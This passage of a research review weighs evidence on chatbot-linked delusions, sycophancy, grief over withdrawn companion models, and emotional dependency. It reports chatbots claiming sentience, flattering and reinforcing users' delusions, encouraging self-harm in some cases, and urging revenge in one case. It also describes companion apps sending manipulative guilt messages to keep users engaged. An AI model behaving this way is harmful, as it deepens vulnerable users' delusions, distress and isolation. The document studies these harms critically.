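None of these studies measures incidence, the rate at which new cases appear in a population. Shah and Morrin wrote in June 2026 that population-level studies were still needed. The most informative study would count first episodes of psychosis in a whole region for several years before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and compare groups that took up chatbots quickly with groups that did not. A rise only among the groups that took them up quickly would make coincidence a much less plausible explanation. If neither set of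 groups saw a rise, that would rule out a large effect but not a small one.

Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, told UCSF Magazine that the University of California San Francisco is inviting psychiatric patients to share their chatbot logs, so that researchers can compare the conversations with what doctors know about each patient's health.

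## Conversation logs and the effects of product changes

A chat log preserves the order of messages between a user and a chatbot, which patients rarely remember exactly and clinicians rarely write down. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose relatives had reported it. Some logs came through the Human Line Project, the support group that also gathered the accounts Morrin and colleagues analyzed, and others came from a survey or journalists' referrals.

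After reading samples, the researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, read each message with the three before it and score how well each code fitted. They then compared the model's labels with the majority view of three human raters on 560 messages, half of which the model had marked as matches. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.57, slightly below the 0.61 that the raters reached among themselves on a similar measure.

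Agreement was much worse for some codes. On whether a chatbot overstated its abilities, the model's labels matched the raters' barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.08). Two researchers read all 133 user messages that the model labeled as violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. The percentages from these logs are therefore approximate, especially for rare events.

Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. All 19 users wrote as though the chatbot were sentient, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest in it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim sentience. The researchers confirmed that users expressed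 thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

### Longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also predicted how many messages remained after each message, allowing for how far the conversation had already gone. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer.

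A chatbot's declarations of love may keep people talking. But a man who is already in love with his chatbot will tend both to talk for hours and to draw such declarations from it, so long conversations and declarations could occur together even if the declarations had no effect on him. The researchers accept that either explanation is possible.

A larger problem is that Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the 15.5% comes only from people already known to have had them. The study also has no logs from heavy users who came to no harm. If chatbots tell those users just as often that their ideas are historic, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded.

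OpenAI made a similar objection, saying that the research covered a small group selected for reported harm and reflected neither typical use nor its newest models (Singh, *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*). The point about newer models has some support. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which scored 36.7% for endorsing delusions on *DelusionEval* (2026), a test with similar codes, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.2%. Still, the logs show that a product on sale to the public produced these replies, and that some of its users were delusional when they received them.

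### Who influences whom

Mehta and colleagues used the same project's logs from 19 users to study whether the chatbots had influenced the users or merely echoed them. They labeled each message only by whether it endorsed a delusion. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. This difference doesn't show who influenced whom, because a chatbot's reply often restates what the user has just written and then adds to it.

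In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades. The log-odds that a user's next message endorses a delusion are

α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the remaining influence of the user's own. The β values set the strength of each influence. Each z rises with every new delusional message and shrinks by a constant proportion each time the user writes. The chatbot's messages follow an equation of the same form, so there are four influences.

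The published estimates for an average participant imply that one delusional message changes the odds of another as follows. The half-life is the number of messages the influenced person or chatbot sends before half the influence fades.

| Influence | Next message | Second message | Third message | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | × 1.25 | × 1.10 | 0.81 |
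| Chatbot on itself | × 2.6 | × 2.1 | × 1.7 | 2.52 |
| User on self | × 2.1 | × 1.8 | × 1.5 | 2.40 |

In a conversation with no delusional messages so far, the average user has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion in the next message. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises that to about 8%. A user's delusional message has a bigger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's has on the user. By the third message the chatbot's effect is larger, though both are small by then.

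The lasting effect is that each side stays consistent with its own earlier messages, particularly the chatbot. Across the logs, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds of another, on average. This fits how chatbots work, since each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. If they are right, making chatbots less likely to agree with users would not be enough, because they would also have to abandon bad ideas they had already endorsed.

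To test whether the chatbot influenced the user, they refitted the model without the path from chatbot to user, which matches the skeptic's view that the user drives the delusion and the chatbot follows. This version fitted the logs significantly worse, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters, when chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 8. But with about 181,000 user messages, even a modest effect would produce a statistic this large. Including the path raised the probability the model gave to what each user actually wrote by less than 1% on average.

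The better fit means that the chatbot's messages help to predict what the user will write, even after taking the user's own earlier messages into account. Economists call this Granger causality. We should expect it if the influence runs both ways, but it can arise in other ways too. Suppose a man hints for an hour that his phone is bugged. The chatbot spells the idea out, and he agrees. The labels show a delusional reply followed by a delusional user message, although he may have been about to say it himself. Language models are built to continue text, so they may often put a user's thought into words just before the user does.

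Even if the chatbot did change the user's next message, the logs don't show how he would have spent the evening without it. He might have told his brother, who would have laughed, or sat alone and become more certain. Refitting the model without the chatbot's influence doesn't show this either, because the data still come from his conversations with the chatbot. The model also resets every influence to zero when a new conversation begins, so it leaves out anything the chatbot has stored or the user remembers from earlier conversations.

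### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An experiment that made a chatbot encourage delusions would be unethical, but companies change their chatbots for other reasons. An update can serve as a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing for many people at once, regardless of their health.

According to OpenAI's two accounts of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, the company had made five major updates to the model since May 2024. For each one, it typically tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The feedback change added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one reply, so it can't measure how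 a month of such replies affects that user.

OpenAI says that the pre-launch safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and were researching emotional reliance, but the launch tests did not yet cover either.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The most flattering version was in general use for only a few days, though ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

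If this version had caused most of the reported harm, new cases should have clustered in late April and then fallen away. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analyzed, however, the harm mostly began at various times from April to September. Some cases also came too early for this version to have caused them. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times investigation, OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1569* summarizes a legal complaint by Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, who says that GPT-4o spent weeks that month validating his belief that he was Jesus.

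The rollback also restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which may have been quite sycophantic too. The update is best seen as a brief peak in a longer period of flattery, so it is a poor dividing line for a before-and-after comparison.

### What else changed that spring

On April 10, two weeks before the update, OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to all of a user's past conversations. In *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, Dupré describes two men who each lost a wife to a spiritual world she had found in ChatGPT. When the men compared notes, they realized that both marriages had begun to break down after the memory change. CBS News interviewed Small, a screenwriter who had used ChatGPT almost daily for about a year and a half before she noticed its replies change that April. She says that many others she has met began to spiral at the same time.

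Small's account is useful because it allows a comparison of the same user before and after the product changed. She had used it for a long time, apparently without trouble, until then. But she and the two husbands were looking back for an explanation, and a well-known launch date is an easy one to settle on. Even if they have the month right, the timing doesn't show whether the memory feature or the flattering update was responsible, and the two may have reinforced each other.

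ChatGPT's user base was also growing, from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to more than 800 million in October. At a constant rate of harm per user, that alone would produce 60% more cases. OpenAI also kept changing the product. In June it made ChatGPT's voice more expressive, including in how it conveyed empathy, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026).

Press coverage affects who comes forward. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man named James who read a New York Times article about people like him and sent it to friends, who had not known how deeply he was involved with an AI project. The article mentioned a support group, which he soon contacted and now helps moderate. Without the article, he might never have appeared in any count, though it did not cause his trouble.

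Fewer of the accounts date the harm to the end of 2025, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August. We would expect this if GPT-5 were safer, and OpenAI says GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. But people whose troubles began in December had only two months to recognize and report them before the collection ended.

OpenAI is better able to tell these explanations apart. Before a launch, it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. If it assigns the versions at random, the comparison is already a randomized trial. OpenAI measures ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and could also count all-night conversations or signs of mania. A small test would contain few such cases, so OpenAI would have to combine several tests or run them for longer.

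### OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress

OpenAI has also searched its users' conversations for signs of distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so these numbers can't be added together.

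OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low figures. If its detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, or 0.05%, about five of every seven people counted in the 0.07% would be healthy. The detector also misses some people who are ill. Even a perfect count would not show how much of the illness ChatGPT had caused.

Repeated estimates of the share of users showing signs of psychosis or attachment would be far more informative than a single estimate. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 in fall 2025 reduced undesirable replies by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance, but it does not report whether the share of users showing these signs then fell. That share should have fallen over the following months if the replies were making people ill, and stayed about the same if people were bringing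 their illness to the chatbot. Running the same detector on conversations from before and after each change in 2025 would be a better test than comparing dates that people remember.

Researchers, including the Vanderbilt group, were still citing the October 2025 estimates in 2026. Those estimates describe a mix of models that OpenAI has since largely replaced, so they may no longer fit current ChatGPT users.

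### When a company changes a companion

In cases of delusion, it is hard to tell whether a product change affected users at all. The effect is much easier to see when the change itself harms them.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's developer responded by removing erotic roleplay for all users. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". Users described their heartbreak on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

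In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) examined 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) before the removal to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%) after it. The share of negative posts also rose, which did not happen over the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Distressed people may be more inclined to post, and the researchers accept that these data can't prove the removal caused the changes.

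They therefore ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined that an update had just taken place. Those who imagined their companion turning cold rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The option of going back to the old version lowered the rating from 51 to 39. These ratings are predictions about an imaginary event, but they are consistent with the posts.

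Something similar happened with a general assistant in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for a chance to say goodbye. These users were campaigning in public and may have used stronger language as a result, so the posts are better evidence that such grief exists than of how common it is.

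OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version with a personality more like the one people had liked, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people. The model remains available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but most of the people who miss Rui have no easy way to use it.

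### Whether this grief is new

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that such a loss has no biological analogue because it is abrupt, absolute and unannounced, and affects every user at once. This describes a companion app that shuts down without warning better than it describes Replika or GPT-4o. Both came back after their first removal, and OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in advance. An online game that closes also disappears for all its players at once.

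Other features of the loss have precedents in human relationships. De Freitas and colleagues compare it to a divorce that comes as a sudden rejection. They also mention relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases, who may feel that someone they love has become a different person. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls the grief ambiguous, because the companion may still be technically accessible when the user already thinks of it as dead. Families of missing people face a similar uncertainty, but they can usually expect sympathy, while someone who mourns a chatbot may be embarrassed to mention it.

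De Freitas and colleagues compared Replika with other products by asking 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. Expected mourning averaged 75 out of 100 for a pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for a favorite brand. Users also expected to mourn a favorite app, car or game character less than Replika, but to be about as disappointed by the loss. They apparently thought of Replika as something to mourn as well as something useful. The researchers recruited them from Replika's official forums, so they were probably more devoted than most users.

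No single precedent covers the whole event. A game's characters have no information about a player's divorce, and no company can change the personalities of a hundred thousand human husbands overnight and change them back the following week. Although the suffering is ordinary grief, the loss is new in kind by the test used here, because nobody can describe it fully without mentioning a chatbot or something very like one.

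It is also much clearer that deployment created this loss than that it created any delusion in the clinical reports. Without the companion, these users would have had nothing to lose, and their distress began when the company acted. This doesn't mean they would have been happier if they had never had a companion, since some were lonely before and said it had helped them.

Keeping GPT-4o would not necessarily have been safer. One user in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards. Withdrawing a model can reinforce a delusion like his, but keeping it available exposes other people to similar replies.

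Withdrawing a chatbot also reveals dependence that already existed. Someone who talked to GPT-4o every night may have seemed content until OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, because distress at a chatbot's absence can't show while the chatbot is available. The grief that began with OpenAI's decision came from a dependence that had been building for months.

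## Usage data and randomized trials on emotional dependency

Most users never lose their chatbot, so researchers usually have to ask them whether they depend on it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 981 people four questionnaires. Two, on loneliness and on contact with friends and family, don't mention chatbots. The third, on emotional dependence, adapts a scale designed for dependence on another person. The fourth, on "problematic use", comes from a scale designed for ChatGPT.

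A made-up example of the fourth kind of item is "I feel uneasy when I can't talk to ChatGPT." Someone who agrees counts as dependent on ChatGPT even if they feel just as uneasy without their phone, because no item mentions phones. Nobody could have scored on this scale in 2015, and people who have never used a chatbot get the lowest score today. The scale therefore partly creates the category it measures. If scores rise as people start using chatbots, those people may have become more dependent, or they may have shifted an existing dependence from something else to chatbots.

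Adapting a scale about partners to chatbots has a different drawback, since researchers have to assume that relying on software is like relying on a person. It would be fairer to ask the same people the same questions about their phones, games and friends, and check whether the total rises after they start using a chatbot.

High scores can also have different causes. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) name three possibilities in the title of their review of research on "problematic artificial intelligence use", *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* Someone who has a chatbot write all her emails may struggle without it but feel no affection for it.

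### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

Another approach is to look for signs of dependency in what people write. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No human read the conversations. The researchers expected some mistakes and treated the results as a rough description.

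Researchers compared two groups of people who talked to ChatGPT aloud. "Power users" had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of its Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, and the others were a random sample. Emotional cues were generally more common among the power users, and a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of them. An average across all users could therefore hide serious problems among a few.

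However, the two groups differed much less in a November 2024 survey answered by 4,076 people. Power users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend or to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, and only a minority of each group called it a friend. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed some of the most attached users.

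### A trial in which everyone had a chatbot

Fang and colleagues ran their trial alongside this analysis. They assigned each participant one of three ChatGPT modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), with about 109 people in each of the nine combinations. Participants had to use the chatbot daily for four weeks but could talk for as long as they liked.

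In the latest version of the paper, from October 2025, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whatever their assigned condition. By contrast, the abstract of the first version, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, and that this advantage shrank with heavy use.

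Phang and colleagues also describe voice as better for well-being "when controlling for usage duration". That adjustment can mislead, because voice may itself affect how long people use the chatbot. Suppose an engaging voice keeps mildly lonely people talking for 20 minutes a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Among people with 20 minutes of daily use, voice users would be less lonely than text users, even if voice had not changed anyone's loneliness.

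With groups of this size, the trial could have missed a small effect of design, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that design is irrelevant. It also can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it, because every participant had a chatbot.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes doesn't show whether chatbots cause the harm either, because people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot for hours. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of a study doesn't solve the problem. If a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, the breakup may make him lonelier and also lead him to use the chatbot more. OpenAI has since replaced the models in both studies, so the levels of attachment they found may not apply to current users.

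Longer surveys can show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and its results support either direction, depending on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

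*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The study could overstate this link if people whose lives had improved were less likely to reply, or understate it if those in the worst trouble dropped out. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates who tends to drop out and adjusts for it, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

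### Assigning people to use a chatbot or not

Researchers can avoid the problem of lonely people choosing chatbots by randomly assigning who uses one. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a trial of this kind in France. It included 12,365 adults, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The researchers asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual.

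The people who talked to AI rated the conversations as pleasant, but by the end of the study they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

This is the best evidence so far that chatbot conversations can cause loneliness that would not otherwise have occurred. Earlier loneliness can't explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the groups at random. They had also published their design in advance, in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), which makes it harder to pick out convenient results.

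It is less clear which part of the task did the harm. Fréget suggested to Fortune that an AI conversation may sometimes prolong rumination and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. But having to discuss private matters every day might make anyone brood on them, and keeping a diary could have the same effect. A third group that wrote about personal matters without AI would have helped separate these explanations.

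UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did include a journaling group. For two weeks, students texted another student, texted a chatbot or kept a journal. The researchers told the chatbot to be a "friendly, positive, and supportive AI friend", according to 404 Media. It expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Ruo-Ning Li, one of the researchers, points out that people talking to a chatbot never get to give anything back. After the trial, the students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep up the routine, which would be surprising if the chatbot had quickly become compulsive.

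*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks and found no significant overall effect on their social health. With only 183 participants, it could easily have missed the small effects that larger trials are designed to detect.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Loneliness and dependence on a chatbot can each occur without the other. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured attachment more directly. The team included researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI.

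The researchers used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They identified a pattern in these numbers that goes with relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, professing emotions and taking a personal interest in the user. They then multiplied this pattern by a factor λ and added it to the model's internal numbers. At λ = 1 the model was very warm, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. By the same measure, the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

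Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. Over the month it rose in all groups, but faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People who had used a warm version also expressed a stronger wish for future AI companionship, again by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", which some researchers also use to explain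 addiction.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and about 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate study, in which 1,506 people talked to the model once and returned a month later. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not significant, so people may say goodbye partly out of politeness.

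The researchers also sorted every participant into one of four groups by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a signal of dependency forming. That percentage means little by itself, because random changes in mood would put some people in each group.

For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the pattern. The published figures imply that about 25% of people with a warm version showed it, compared with 21% of those with a cold one. Warmth thus created some cases, but most people who showed the pattern with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too. Discussing emotional topics with a warm version had a larger effect, producing one additional case for every 11 people compared with discussing politics with a cold version.

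These results suggest that attachment is avoidable, since developers can choose how warm to make a chatbot. Attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5, not far above the typical 2025 model, and fell when the model became more effusive. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference. This is somewhat surprising because some users blamed ChatGPT's memory for the delusions of spring 2025, but the trial studied attachment in the general population and may have little bearing on delusions.

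Warmth had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had talked to the model only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity rather than direct harm. The French trial points to harm, and its comparison is stronger because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

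### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery might also bring users back. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much a sycophantic reply changed ratings compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

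| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Likelihood of returning for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the other person and had presumably partly made up their minds. Participants in the live chats felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make repairs. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, in which 75% of those in the critical condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

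The study had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot improving people's views rather than the sycophantic one worsening them. If so, comparing a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot would show a smaller harm.

The "dependence" in the paper's title mainly refers to participants saying, after one exchange, that they intended to return to the chatbot. Emotional dependency, as defined here, requires that users feel distress when the chatbot is absent or that it displace their other relationships, and the experiments measured neither. They do suggest a way dependency could develop, because a user who never apologizes to his friends may lose some of them while the chatbot that took his side remains available.

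In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply more if they thought a human had written it, but the flattery affected their judgment about equally whether they attributed it to a human or an AI. This suggests that people were susceptible to flattery before chatbots existed. Chatbots make flattery easier to get, since they endorse people more readily than other people do and can do so at any hour.

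### Relief and dependency from the same feature

Chatbots can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a warm and empathetic chatbot reduced their loneliness about as much as talking to another person. One that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a useless one had none. People who talked to the chatbot every day for a week also felt less lonely. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, although showing that the chatbot was the reason would require a comparison group.

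These findings can be reconciled with the French trial. Someone may feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier after a month if the conversations take up evenings they would have spent with friends. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, a researcher named Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which eases loneliness without meeting a person's long-term needs. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also fits this explanation. Its warm versions improved people's mood by only about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the cold ones did, and the benefit shrank over the month.

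If displacement is the main problem, the effect of using a chatbot should depend on what it displaces. A student who stays in to talk to a chatbot may miss dinner with her roommates, but a housebound man of 85 may have no company to miss, so the same conversation could leave him better off. A population average could hide both effects, and a trial would need to recruit many isolated people to tell them apart.

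Warmth seems to both relieve loneliness and create attachment, since people have little reason to miss a chatbot that never comforted them. It produced the largest reduction in loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues found, and it made participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial sadder when their conversations ended. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of companion users whom other researchers call "satisfied dependents". They report less loneliness but more problematic use, so a questionnaire that measured only one of these would make them seem only helped or only harmed.

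Constant availability may work in the same way. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that companions cost little or nothing, are there at any hour and don't seem annoyed when someone keeps coming back. That is a comfort at three in the morning. But a friend's irritation at a fourth call in one night limits how much a person can rely on that friend, and a chatbot has no such limit unless its developer adds one.

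The two effects can be partly separated. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the warm and cold versions equally helpful, and they came to like the cold ones more over time. A developer could probably reduce the warmth without losing much when someone wants help with a practical problem, but reducing it for someone who wants comfort might remove the benefit along with the risk. Encouraging that person to call a friend might be a better safeguard because it would address displacement directly, but none of these trials tested it.

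### Radio hosts, celebrities and games

People formed one-sided attachments long before chatbots. In 1956, the American social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "para-social interaction" for the way audiences come to feel that they know a performer. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio program from the early 1950s in which an unnamed woman spoke to each listener as though he were her sweetheart. Much like a companion app, she used endearments, was reliably affectionate and asked for nothing in return. Many listeners wrote to her.

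The main difference is that she said the same thing to everyone, whereas a chatbot replies to each user, which makes the attachment easier to mistake for a mutual one. A trial comparing a chatbot with a favorite podcast or television series would help show whether this makes the attachment stronger or more harmful.

Compulsive gaming is a closer comparison for people who can't stop. PsyPost reports on a study of people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. Some had tried to quit and failed, or became distressed when they couldn't get access. The most common type was someone absorbed in escapist roleplay, who could extend a fictional world indefinitely, rather than a lonely person with an AI partner. That description would also fit many players of online games.

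*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that at the four-week follow-up of the Replika trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The participants had not sought out a companion, so they may have been less susceptible than Replika's usual customers. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every chatbot habit as a sign of harm.

The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder as a diagnosis for people who lose control over their gaming, put it ahead of other parts of life, and keep playing despite harm, normally for at least 12 months. The trials described here lasted four weeks or less, so they could not have detected a chatbot equivalent. They can show that a chatbot increases loneliness or attachment. These might be early steps toward such a disorder, but most people who enjoy a game or miss a companion never develop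 one.

Emotional dependency on a chatbot is therefore mostly an old failure, since people without chatbots can also rely on one source of comfort until it crowds out sleep and friends. The loss people feel when a company changes or withdraws a companion chatbot is different because it has no complete precedent.

Companion apps can hold on to people in one way that radio could not. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt or hints that the user would miss something. These messages significantly increased engagement. Possessive partners have always used the same tactic, but any additional dependency the apps' messages produce would not have occurred otherwise, and the companies could prevent it by removing the messages.

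## Experiments and field studies on over-reliance

People can rely too heavily on a chatbot without feeling attached to it. The bookkeeper in the earlier example copied a chatbot's tax figures without checking them and lost the ability to calculate them. These failures are separate because a person can accept a wrong answer only if the chatbot makes a mistake, but can lose a skill, or never gain it, even if every answer is right. A more accurate chatbot would therefore not keep people from losing skills or failing to learn them.

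Over-reliance on computers predates chatbots. Psychologists who study cockpits and control rooms use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to follow a computer's advice instead of looking for themselves. In an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that announced when something needed attention. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it more often than students who had only the gauges. Many also followed the aid when it was wrong, even though their gauges were correct.

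### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such lapses are hard to prevent. She wrote about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over if it fails. The company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. Even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

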